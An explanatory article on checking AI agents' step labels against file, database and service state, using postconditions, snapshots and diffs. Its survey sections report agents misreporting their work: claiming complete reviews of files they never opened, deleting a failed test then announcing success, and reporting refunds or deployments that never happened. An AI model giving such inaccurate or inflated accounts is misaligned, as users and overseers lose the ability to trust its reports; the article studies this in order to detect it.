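# Verifying computer action step labels against recorded environment state changes

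## Step labels, recorded actions and the state of a computer

A computer-use agent is a program built around a language model that operates a computer on someone's behalf. It clicks, types, runs commands and calls other software directly. The harness, the software that carries out these actions for the model, usually keeps a log of them. Few users read that log, relying instead on step labels, which are short descriptions of what one or more recorded actions did, such as "Saved the report as PDF". Most labels contain a claimed effect, meaning a change in the world that supposedly took place. That claim can be wrong even when every click in the log is real, because a click can fail to have its intended effect. Checking a label means looking for the effect itself in whatever records exist, such as files, databases, screenshots or the replies of online services.

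### From log to label

In an invented example, the owner of a small firm asks an agent on 30 September 2026 to finish the month's paperwork for a client. The agent works for a couple of minutes, partly through the screen and partly through tool calls, which are requests sent directly to another program. The shortened log below includes the labels the owner sees.

| Recorded actions | Step label |
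|---|---|
| `mouse.singleclick (0.02, 0.05)`, `mouse.singleclick (0.06, 0.44)`, `key.type "September report.pdf"`, `key.type ENTER` | (1) "Saved the September report as PDF" |
| `crm.update_client(id=2071, address="14 Mill Lane")`, response `ok` | (2) "Updated the client's address in the customer database" |
| `mouse.singleclick (0.08, 0.11)`, `key.type "accountant"`, `key.type ENTER`, `mouse.singleclick (0.31, 0.87)`, `mouse.singleclick (0.07, 0.93)` | (3) "Emailed the report to the accountant" |
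| `calendar.create_reminder(date="2026-10-05", text="Call accountant")`, response `accepted` | (4) "Scheduled a reminder for Monday" |

The mouse and keyboard entries imitate those that Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) recorded in *Desktop-Delta Bench* from people doing office work on a Linux desktop. The numbers in brackets are screen positions, given as fractions of the screen's width and height. In the first row, only the file name indicates that a report was exported, so a person or program has to infer the export.

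Fixed rules can do part of the labelling. The recorder that Pillai and colleagues built treats keystrokes within a second of each other as one text entry, and everything from the press of a modifier key to the release of the base key as one key command. Further rules sort every event into one of five families: click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command. A labeller built this way would print "Pressed Ctrl+S", which is almost always true but uninformative. A rule that printed "Saved the file" for every Ctrl+S in the log would be wrong whenever the disk was full or a different window had keyboard focus.

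More often the acting model writes its own labels. Its context includes the user's request, so it can name the client and the accountant where a rule would have only coordinates. Its context also includes its own plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's work: its stated plan, the log of its calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness logs the calls as they happen. This makes the log the most reliable of the three, although how far to trust records written by the harness is a separate question.

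A second model can also read the log afterwards and summarise it, so that the agent does not label its own work. The second model still has to infer the effect from the actions. If the log shows a click on "Send", the second model will probably write "Emailed the report", as the agent would have.

### State and observation

Whether the report reached the accountant is a fact about state: everything about the computer and its connected services that could differ as a result of an action, visible or not. Pillai and colleagues give a useful decomposition for the desktop part. At a moment *t* they write

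s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)

Here *v* is the visible interface. The hidden application state, *h*, includes which field has focus, what the clipboard holds and which documents have unsaved changes. The persistent state, *p*, consists of files, saved documents and attachments. The process state, *r*, covers which processes are running and whether a program has hung. The task context, *c*, includes any corrections and safety constraints.

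A screenshot is an observation, a partial record of state. In the paper's notation o_t = R(s_t), where R stands for rendering, and R loses information. Two states can differ while their pictures agree, or very nearly agree: s ≠ s′ but R(s) = R(s′). Pillai and colleagues' example is a file before and after saving, where the only visible difference may be one character in the title bar. The PDF label is a slightly worse case. Exporting a document writes a new file somewhere on the disk and leaves the editing window much as it was, so a screenshot taken after a successful export can match one taken after an export that quietly failed. The opposite happens too. A blinking cursor changes the picture and nothing that anyone cares about. (Pillai and colleagues went on to test how well models read such pictures, which bears on checks of the interface.)

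Like screenshots, other kinds of observation omit part of the computer's state. A directory listing gives the names, sizes and dates of files but not their contents. A database query returns only the rows that match it. Each kind of observation has, in effect, its own R and its own set of state differences that it doesn't show.

A stored observation of some part of the state at one moment is a snapshot, and the list of differences between two snapshots of the same part is a diff. Suppose the harness lists the owner's Documents folder before and after the export. The diff might consist of one line:

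`+ September report.pdf   184 KB   30 Sep 16:42`

That line is decent evidence for the PDF label, and far better than the screenshot, but it doesn't establish that the file opens or that it contains September's figures rather than August's. If the diff had been empty, the export might still have worked and put the file in Downloads, because a diff only shows changes in the parts of the state that someone chose to record. Pillai and colleagues point out that there are usually several unobserved states between successive observations, in which the user, another program or the system may have changed something. A new file in the folder could, for example, have come from a program that synchronises files with another machine.

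The five components also cover only one computer. This mattered little for Pillai and colleagues, because the browser tasks in their recordings used local pages and needed no network. In the September labels, only the PDF has its whole effect on the owner's disk. The customer database probably runs on a server, the email matters only if it reaches the accountant's mailbox, and the reminder has to reach a calendar service and then go off on Monday, five days after the label appeared. Checking these labels requires a sixth component, the state of connected services, which is the hardest of the six to observe from the owner's machine.

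### How often agents' reports go wrong

Checking step labels is useful only if they are wrong often enough to matter, and few studies have directly measured the accuracy of single-step labels. Several 2026 studies examine the reports that agents write after a longer stretch of work, mostly programming, and those reports are unreliable enough to justify checking the labels.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench around reading files, a job where the truth is easy to establish. They gave 12 agents five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, each with between 100 and 519 files. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The tools worked and no file was missing. Each agent attempted each task 20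 times, except that one model refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers then checked the record of every tool call. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents, which are helpers that can take on part of the work. Even by this generous standard, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report misled the user. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported having read all 240 in full.

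A true report can still mislead by omission. GPT-5.6-terra, checking whether a payments service was ready for release, correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But it had left 85 of them unread, and compiling a file doesn't show the model what is in it. A step label can mislead in the same way if its verb is accurate but leads the reader to assume the model did more.

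Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that had touched every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring them to delegate work to subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the total number of misleading reports fell by about a third.

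These rates are high, and the tasks were designed to produce them. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler collections of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour, and they warn against applying the percentages to agents' work in general. Severe cases appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one example, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick, a message very similar to a step label.

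Accurate reports can also omit most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. For each session, they matched the claims in the final report to entries in the log. On average, the report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. When they gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action taken, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

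The one-in-eleven figure shows that the reports compress the sessions, but not that their claims are dishonest or badly chosen. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the procedure matches each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however honest and well chosen they were. Step labels also compress, though usually less, since each covers a handful of actions.

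Their finding about plans seems to me-the-reader more worrying for labels.

The further a session departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). An agent that writes its own labels could likewise describe the step it meant to take instead of the one it took, though nobody has measured this for single steps.

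Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not classify, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of the 99 and the human coding accepted 36%. Agreement beyond chance was very low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they draw no conclusion from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported. The study therefore does not show that the reports were false. A model that credits the agent too easily when reading a log is also a poor candidate for writing labels from that log.

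In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often reports from the same collection of sessions were unfaithful. One author annotated 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. They counted claims that go beyond the evidence as unfaithful, as well as those the evidence contradicts, which helps explain why this rate is higher than Zhang's 2%.

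### Checking the transcript and checking the state

OverclaimBench compares an agent's report with the transcript, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. The transcript is enough to check a claim to have read a file, because the claim is only that the agent read it. A claim to have changed something must also be checked against the computer's state, to see whether the action had its effect.

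All four September labels pass a transcript check because the log contains the export, the update call, the click on "Send" and the request for a reminder. But the address may have gone into the wrong client's record, and the email may still be in the outbox.

A transcript check is better at refuting labels than at confirming them. One of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded by hand was a report that changes had been pushed (uploaded to a shared repository), but the log contained no push command. If the log is complete, the missing command is nearly decisive evidence against the claim, though some effects can occur without a command, as when a word processor saves a document automatically. When the command does appear, the label may still be false. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had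 pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request concerned, so the requested delivery had not happened. In another case, an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the older version.

Such cases seem to be the most common. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 3.8% misreported whether or when an action occurred, or what it changed, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The sample leans towards failures that users notice, and users notice a broken program sooner than a misdescribed command. Even so, it suggests that checking only whether the agent acted will miss most of what users complain about.

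*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used a program to compare the final state of the environment in simulated customer-service tasks with the state that each task required. In one failure, an airline agent announced a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents using models of the GPT-4 generation claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they had recorded an explicit verdict on their own work. These percentages are shares of failed runs, and false claims of success occurred in about 6% of all 9,876 customer-service runs.

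Advani's check covers whole tasks, so a failure doesn't show whether a particular label is false. An agent that issued the promised refund but didn't change the seat would fail the task, even though its sentence about the refund was true. To find the false sentence, a checker has to test each claimed effect separately.

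## Turning a label into a claim that can be checked

A label such as "Clicked Save to finish the report" states an attempt and a purpose, and implies an effect. The attempt is clicking Save, which the log can confirm. The effect is the change the click should have caused, which is that the file on the disk now holds the current text. The purpose is to finish the report. Whether the report is finished depends on what its readers want from it, and no file or database records that. Comparing recorded states therefore tests only the effect.

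A single verb often blurs the distinction between action, effect and purpose. "Submitted the form" may mean that the agent pressed the button or that the receiving office now has the form. "Fixed the login error" presents a purpose as already achieved. Some purposes can be tested, so a checker can treat them as effects. In this case, it can log in with the account that failed before. "Made the report easier to read" has no such test, so a state check can cover only the edit to the file.

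### The state before and the state after

A postcondition is a statement that must be true after a step if the step's label is true. The idea comes from program verification. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out axioms and rules for proving properties of programs. In its notation, P {Q} R means that if statement P (the precondition) is true before program Q starts, statement R (the postcondition) is true when Q finishes. Such a proof covers every run of the program, but a label concerns only one run, usually of software whose code the checker has never seen, so the checker has to evaluate the postcondition on recorded states instead of proving it.

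That evaluation needs the state before the step as well as the state after it. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, accordingly define a postcondition as an assertion that relates the input and output states of a method, meaning a named piece of a program. With s for the state before and s′ for the state after, "Created the file f" becomes

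created(f) = f ∉ files(s) ∧ f ∈ files(s′)

or in words, f was absent before and is present now. Suppose that an older "September report.pdf" had been in the folder since Tuesday and that Wednesday's export failed without an error message. The end state looks right, because it contains a PDF with the right name. But the first half of the formula is false, and so is the label "Created the September PDF".

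Other verbs set different conditions on s. "Deleted the draft" requires the draft to exist in s, or the check could credit an agent with deleting a file that never existed. "Made sure the backup folder exists" is one of the few labels that can be checked from s′ alone.

### The four September labels

The table gives a postcondition for each of the owner's labels from 30 September and lists the part that depends on the earlier state in a separate column.

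| Step label | What must be true after the step | What the state before must show |
|---|---|---|
| (1) "Saved the September report as PDF" | "September report.pdf" is in the chosen folder, opens as a PDF and matches the report | The report's text at the moment of export, and no PDF of that name or an older version of it |
| (2) "Updated the client's address in the customer database" | The intended client's record has the address 14 Mill Lane | A different address in the same record |
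| (3) "Emailed the report to the accountant" | The accountant's mailbox holds a message with the September report attached | No such message |
| (4) "Scheduled a reminder for Monday" | The calendar has a reminder for 5 October 2026 with the text "Call accountant" | No such reminder |

The second row refers to "the intended client" rather than client 2071, the number in the logged call. If the agent picked the wrong client and the checker copies 2071 from the log, the check still passes, because the wrong client's record now has the new address. The names and values in a postcondition should come from the user's request wherever possible. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) makes the same point about programs, where a specification extracted from code may inherit its bugs.

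In the third row, "emailed" could mean either that the message left the owner's outbox or that the accountant received it. The first is easier to establish, but the owner probably cares about the second. The log also doesn't name the attachment; it records only a click at a pair of coordinates. In the fourth row, "scheduled" covers the calendar entry. A snapshot from 30 September can't show whether the reminder will go off on Monday.

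The last three postconditions, however exact, still concern state outside the owner's machine.

### "Changed only the address"

The second label reports an occurrence, and one good record can support it. The obvious candidate is a read-back, a separate query made after the write that asks the database what it now holds, set beside a copy of the record from before. "Changed only the client's address" adds a much larger claim:

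for every item x in scope except the address, x(s) = x(s′)

One altered phone number refutes the claim that nothing else changed. Supporting the claim requires a record of everything in scope before and after the step, and someone has to define the scope as the client's record, the table of clients or the whole database. Even for a single record, the claim is often literally false because many databases also update a "last modified" time. A usable version therefore needs a list of permitted changes.

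Robot planners ran into a related difficulty in the 1960s. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program that represented each of a robot's actions by a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The delete list names facts that might no longer be true after the action, and the add list names facts that become true. For pushing an object k from place m to place n, they wrote:

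- precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m
- delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m
- add list: the robot is at n; k is at n

Most claimed effects fit this pattern. "Created" adds a fact, "deleted" removes one, and "moved" does both. Whatever is on neither list stays the same in the planner's model, so nobody has to write that pushing one box leaves the other boxes where they are. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating everything an action does not change. *'. . . and nothing else changes'* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1993) points out that the problem arises in every formal specification written with preconditions and postconditions. *″And nothing else″*, by the same three authors, identifies the missing piece as a way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)".

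In 1980, Reiter proposed a default that treats a fact as unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. According to Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, the default remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. It suits a planner, which works out what should happen, but a checker can't use it because the checker has to determine whether anything else changed.

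Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator, which changes the planner's model of the world, from the action routine, which moves the robot. In their terms, a model that sees a click on Save and writes "Saved the file" has applied the operator.

Their lists also show how easy it is to miss side effects. When the robot goes somewhere, the planner must delete its record of the direction the robot was facing, although direction is not one of the action's parameters. Some facts also depend on others. Whether two boxes are next to each other depends on their positions, so the program links "next to" to both positions and deletes it when either box moves. Similarly, a new address can change a client's delivery zone or tax rate.

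People who read "Updated the client's address" usually assume that the rest of the record is unchanged, although the label doesn't include that claim. I would give a verdict on the claimed change and list any other changes from the diff separately, next to the verdict.

### Supported, contradicted or undecided

The records of a step usually fit more than one pair of states (s, s′). A label is supported if its postcondition is true in every pair that fits, contradicted if it is false in every pair, and undecided if it is true in some and false in others. Almost every label would be undecided if the checker counted every possible pair, because any record might be corrupt or forged. In practice, the checker sets aside far-fetched pairs, and how many it can set aside depends on how much it trusts each source.

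If a listing of the Documents folder shows no new file, the PDF label is undecided as long as the export could have gone to Downloads. The listing contradicts the label if it is complete and the recorded export dialog shows Documents as the destination. For the email, a copy in the Sent folder leaves delivery undecided, while a message still in the outbox comes close to contradicting the label.

A checker with only two verdicts has to put such cases on one side or the other. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, avoid this in an agent for long computer tasks. Each requirement of a task is pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier's decision, backed by evidence, can change its status. The agent's own announcement that it has finished counts as a proposal. In one task the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document. The verifier found no matching file and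 left the requirement pending, and it marked the export as verified only after the image turned up on the disk. (Pending is a little broader than undecided, since it also covers requirements that the verifier hasn't looked at yet.)

A label that claims two effects needs a separate verdict for each. "Saved and emailed the report" is supported only if both the save and the email are supported, and contradicted if either one is contradicted.

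### Postconditions written by language models

An agent can produce dozens of labels in a session, too many for someone to write a formula for each by hand. Language models can turn ordinary sentences into postconditions, and several studies have measured how well they do it. All of these studies concern program code, so applying their results to step labels is an inference.

A postcondition used to check a label can be too weak, so that it accepts false labels, or too strong, so that it rejects true ones. Prasetya and colleagues illustrate both errors with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The postcondition "the result is in the list" is too weak because it accepts a program that returns the smallest number. Adding "the result is not negative" makes it too strong because it rejects −2, the correct answer for the list −5, −2, −10.

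In early work, Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write correct postconditions for up to 96% of a set of short Python problems, and that the correct ones caught up to 81% of buggy programs on average. But "correct" here only means that the right program never violates the postcondition, so even the statement "true" would pass.

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, used harder material, with 420 methods from 121 real software projects and about 24 deliberately broken versions of each method. They called a set of postconditions correct if the original method satisfied it in all the project's tests, and complete if the set also rejected every broken version. The table shows single attempts by the two strongest of the five models they tested.

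| Model | Material given | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Description only | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Description and code | 65.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 | Description only | 43.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | Description and code | 52.0% | 29.8% |

The description-only rows are closest to a label checker's situation, since the checker has a sentence and no source code. Completeness is a strict standard, because missing one broken version out of 24 counts as failure. A label check could miss a few kinds of error and still be useful. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Still, most of the postconditions that passed as correct accepted some wrong behaviour.

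Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 incorrect sets and found that 54% misused the specification language. In Java, more than half of these misuses confused the states before and after the method ran, applying the marker for the earlier value to something that existed only afterwards. Another 34% included requirements that neither the code nor the description supported. In one of these, the description covered removing repeated and trailing underscores, but the model also prohibited leading ones. Of 50 correct sets that missed a defect, 78% constrained the returned value too loosely and 16% left part of an object's state unconstrained, which is the frame problem again. A short guide to the language raised Claude's share of correct sets from 62.9% to 81.4%, but its share of complete sets only from 20.7% to 28.3%.

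Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 older models to write full postconditions for 40 tasks, ten times each. No model solved all 40. The best models rarely accepted wrong outputs, but even for them, each kind of error exceeded 25% on some tasks.

One remedy is to test each postcondition on cases it should reject. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a weak, a strong and a correct postcondition for the same program in different attempts. The program passed formal verification every time, and only the tests exposed the bad versions. Four of the 110 programs had a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong, and giving the model the results of such negative tests led it to a correct solution.

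An easy negative test for a step label that describes a change is to evaluate its postcondition on the pair (s, s), with the same state as both before and after. If the postcondition is true of that pair, it would pass even when nothing had happened.

### Contracts for tools

When the agent works through tool calls, the conditions can be written once per tool instead of once per label. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a Hoare-style contract. The precondition determines whether the agent may call the tool, and the postcondition determines whether the system accepts the result. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on three groups of tasks using real services was 57.0%. It fell to 52.5% without the precondition checks and to 46.2% without the postcondition checks.

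The contracts rejected 29.4% of tool calls on those tasks, 17.6% before the call and 11.8% after it. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these rejections were correct. One of their examples is doubtful. A weather service returned 72 degrees and sunny for New York, and the system discarded the answer because the contract also required humidity, which the user hadn't asked about.

ToolGate's postconditions have a more basic limit for label checking, because they check only the result a tool returns and the system's own list of trusted facts, not the state of the environment. Such a contract for the address update could require an `ok` response in the right format, and that response would pass even if the database hadn't changed.

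*Contract2Tool* (2026) has models infer contracts from evidence about each tool, then measures how closely these match reference contracts and how well an agent works with them. It notes that an imperfect contract may still make an agent more reliable. However, a contract that helps an agent choose its next tool can still give a checker the wrong verdict on a label. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses contract violations to alert agents to silent failures, which are calls that report success without having the requested effect. It leaves open how to detect failures that the contract's vocabulary cannot express. For example, a contract with no term for "the right client" cannot catch an update to the wrong one.

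### Labels that resist translation

Vague verbs have no single postcondition. Endres and colleagues describe a function that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 3, 4, depending on whether one copy of the 2 should stay, and GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. The label "Removed duplicate contacts" has the same ambiguity, with worse consequences. A checker can test every reasonable reading and give a firm verdict only if the result is the same for all of them.

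"Handled the invoice" can't be turned into a checkable claim because it could mean paying, filing or forwarding the invoice, which have almost nothing in common. "Cleaned up the Downloads folder" at least suggests that the folder holds fewer files than before, but that would also be true if the agent had deleted a contract the owner needed. "Cleaned up" also implies that nothing of value was lost. It is better to replace such a label with one that has a postcondition, such as "Deleted 14 installer files".

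Labels for steps that only read, such as "Checked the client's balance", don't claim that anything changed. The transcript can show whether the reading took place. A state check can test whether reading changed anything, which it sometimes does. For example, opening an email usually marks it as read. The label "The client owes £420" describes a single state, so one good read-back from around that time can test it.

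The label "Found no unpaid invoices" is a claim about every invoice in scope, so one unpaid invoice refutes it. An empty search result supports the label only if the search worked and covered the right place. An expired login or a wrong date filter can also produce an empty result. ToolGate's contracts reject all empty results, and these rejections account for 6.3% of all calls in the tasks above. Liu and colleagues call these results silent failures, although some may have been correct because there was nothing to find. A better check is to run a second search through the same route for an invoice known to exist. If that search also returns nothing, the first result doesn't support the label.

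Errors are hardest to notice when a postcondition is true but weaker than what the reader takes the label to mean. For example, "A file named September report.pdf exists" is true whatever the file contains. Wu and colleagues reviewed 100 points during tasks where a check based on evidence such as files and command outputs disagreed with a check based on screenshots. The evidence-based check was right in 63 cases and the screenshot-based check in 31. They attribute the evidence-based check's mistakes to outdated evidence and to matching a proxy for the real requirement. A checker can at least show the user the postcondition it tested. With a message such as "Supported: a new PDF with this name is in Documents", the user can see that the file's contents have not been checked.

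## Comparing files and databases before and after a step

A checker can verify any effect on files or database records in the same way that it compares folder listings from before and after an export. It chooses a scope, takes a snapshot, lets the agent act, takes a second snapshot, computes the diff and tests the postcondition. What the check can find depends largely on what the checker records and what it counts as a difference.

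### Scope, snapshots and diffs

For the PDF label, comparing only the Documents folder takes the least work. Comparing the owner's whole home folder would also catch an export to Downloads or the desktop, but that folder contains browser caches and program logs that change every few seconds. Leaving those out can miss changes to settings, which programs often keep in the same hidden folders. A workable compromise is to take a detailed snapshot of the folders that the request concerns and a quick listing of everything else.

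The simplest useful snapshot of a folder is a list of file paths, each with a fingerprint of the file's contents. If F(p) is the fingerprint at path p before the step and F′(p) the fingerprint after it, the diff has three parts:

- created: paths that are in F′ but not in F
- deleted: paths that are in F but not in F′
- changed: paths that are in both, with F(p) ≠ F′(p)

A renamed file appears as one deletion and one creation, which the checker can pair up because the fingerprints match.

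Comparing files requires both their paths and their fingerprints. In *Investigating 3D Printer Residual Data* (2019), investigators copied a printer's storage before and after using the printer, then hid every file whose fingerprint was already in the first copy and inspected the rest by hand. One print file was already in the first copy, so the filter hid it and they had to look it up by location. The same filter would hide the file created by a step labeled "Copied the invoice template to the September folder", since that file has a new path but the same contents as the template.

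Timing can also distort a snapshot. Many programs save a document by writing a temporary file and then renaming it over the old version. A listing taken between those two operations shows a stray temporary file and an unchanged document. Repeating the listing until two in a row match avoids most of these errors. Files in a large folder can change during a long scan, but some file systems can freeze a consistent view of the disk first.

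A stored snapshot can be faulty. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026), a study of a portable radio's memory card, reports that all but one of 156 files on the card matched, byte for byte, their copies in the remains of a ZIP archive. The archived copy of the other file, a map, failed its own checksum, so the mismatch is poor evidence that anyone had altered the file on the card. A checker that stores a checksum with each snapshot can rule out this kind of false alarm.

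### Ways to detect a change

The quickest method compares each file's size and modification time, which the file system already stores. It doesn't read file contents, so it can check hundreds of thousands of files in seconds. It misses an edit if the file's size stays the same and a program then restores the old modification time, as some copying and unpacking tools do. It also flags some unchanged files, because saving a document without editing it usually updates the time.

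A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from all of a file's bytes. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains that a small change to the file produces a very different hash, and that two different files are extremely unlikely to share one. Because the checker must read every byte, hashing 200 gigabytes at 500 megabytes a second takes nearly seven minutes, which is far too long to repeat after every click. Checkers can avoid most of that time by hashing only files whose size or timestamp has changed, but they may miss the few edits that alter neither.

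Hashes are often too sensitive for checking a step's label. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) notes that merely changing a media file's encoding settings gives it completely different bytes. A checker can instead decode the file as an image, document or spreadsheet and compare its contents.

*RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which image files had different hashes but identical pixels. Its agents study a running application and try to build a copy of it. One agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, was rebuilding a Windows image-processing program and compared four image files from the original with the corresponding files from its own version. All four pairs had different hashes. After decoding, two resized images were identical in every pixel, while the other two, which were plots, differed in 10,378 and 9,863 of their 307,200 pixels,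 or about 3%. A before-and-after check has the same problem when a program re-encodes an image without altering it.

Decoding can also miss changes, because the checker must choose which content to compare. Comparing pixels works for "Cropped the photo", but for "Removed the location data from the photo" it would find no difference even if the step had worked, because the file stores the location separately from the pixels. Decoding also requires software that can read the format, and a fault in that software can look like a fault in the file.

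Operating systems can also notify a program when files change. This catches short-lived changes that a pair of snapshots would miss, and it uses few resources while nothing is happening. But a notification usually gives only a path and a type of event, so the checker still needs an earlier copy to find out what changed. Notifications can also miss changes. The standard notification interface on Linux, inotify, watches individual folders, not whole trees. It also discards events when its queue is full and does not report changes that a program makes by mapping a file into memory.

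A copy-on-write layer records changes by storing them apart from the original files. The agent works on top of a read-only copy of the disk, and the system puts every new or altered file in the layer, along with markers for deleted files. After the step, the checker needs to examine only that layer. Some systems copy a file into the layer as soon as a program opens it for writing, so the layer can include files that did not change. The main drawback is that the session has to start inside the layer, which is easy for an agent in a virtual machine or container but much less convenient on a desktop that the owner is also using.

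### A PDF with the wrong sheet

Suppose the owner's report is one sheet in a workbook that has a sheet for each month, and the August sheet was open when the agent chose "Export". The two snapshots of Documents might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| File | Before, 16:41 | After, 16:43 |
|---|---|---|
| `Reports 2026.xlsx` | 61 KB, hash `4be1…90c2` | 61 KB, hash `4be1…90c2` |
| `August report.pdf` | 183 KB, hash `d07a…3f18` | 183 KB, hash `d07a…3f18` |
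| `September report.pdf` | absent | 184 KB, hash `9c41…e07b` |

The diff contains one new file with the right name, a plausible size and a modification time that fits the step. The file opens as a PDF. These facts would support the label if the postcondition required nothing more.

The hash of the new file doesn't reveal the error either. It differs from the hash of `August report.pdf`, but two exports of the same sheet can also have different hashes because programs commonly write the export time into a PDF. The checker has to extract the text and compare it with the workbook. If the PDF has the heading "August 2026" and a total of £3,180, while the September sheet has a total of £4,275, the PDF contradicts the label.

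That comparison assumes the workbook on the disk matched the one on the screen. If the owner had just corrected the September total to £4,310 without saving, a correct export would contain £4,310, but the file on the disk would still contain £4,275. The checker would then reject a true label. To avoid this, the checker needs either the sheet's contents in the program at the moment of export or a save immediately beforehand.

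*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a tool that reads cell values, number formats, fonts and layout directly from saved files on disk. Using Claude Opus 5, the agent scored 93.5% on 361 desktop tasks, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent with the same model. How much of that gap comes from reading files back is unknown, because the agent could still inspect saved files when the researchers switched off their checks on actions to measure the checks' effect.

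Reading a file back doesn't help if the agent tests the wrong postcondition, as happened in one of the failures in that experiment. The task was to convert uppercase text in a document to lowercase. The agent converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, then correctly confirmed in the saved file that it had done so. The reference document, however, had every letter in lowercase.

### Comparing database records

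A database diff works on rows instead of files. The checker reads the relevant tables before and after the step, matches rows by their identifiers, and lists the rows that appeared, the rows that disappeared and the fields that changed. For the address label, a clean result would be a single line:

`clients, row 2071: address "9 Station Road" → "14 Mill Lane"`

Hashing a database file is a poor substitute for comparing its rows. SQLite, a small database built into many desktop programs, can keep recent changes in a separate log file, so the main file may have the same hash after a successful write. When SQLite later merges the log into the main file, the hash changes although no row does. Reading the rows through SQLite avoids both errors if the program has committed its changes. Until then, other programs normally can't see the new values, and the program that wrote them can still cancel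 them.

Tests of agents in simulated businesses rely heavily on database comparison. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee, and the agent looks up and changes records through tools. Every attempt starts from the same database and runs in isolation, so changes from one attempt can't affect another.

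When the agent finishes, a program compares the whole database with a reference end state prepared in advance. It compares hashes first and, if they differ, compares individual fields. An attempt fails if a required change is missing, a value is wrong, or the agent created a duplicate record or changed an unrelated one. In 30 of the workflows, a language model also checks whether the agent's final message has a required property.

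Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, passing 66.5% of attempts. It passed 241 of the 507 workflows in all 20 of its attempts. The failures matter more for labels, because many would give a reader who saw only the end of the session little reason to doubt that the agent had succeeded. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 attempts failed. In 80.9% of the failures, the agent had declared itself finished and had made at least one call meant to change something. In 67.2%, the last response from a tool also contained no explicit error.

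The comparison found a wrong value in 77.6% of the failed attempts, an unintended extra effect in 43.3% and a missing effect in 25.4%, with many attempts in more than one group. The comparison largely determined which attempts counted as failures, so these figures don't measure its accuracy. The share with extra effects still matters for checking labels, because a checker that tests only claimed effects will never examine a change that no label mentions.

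### From a whole task to one label

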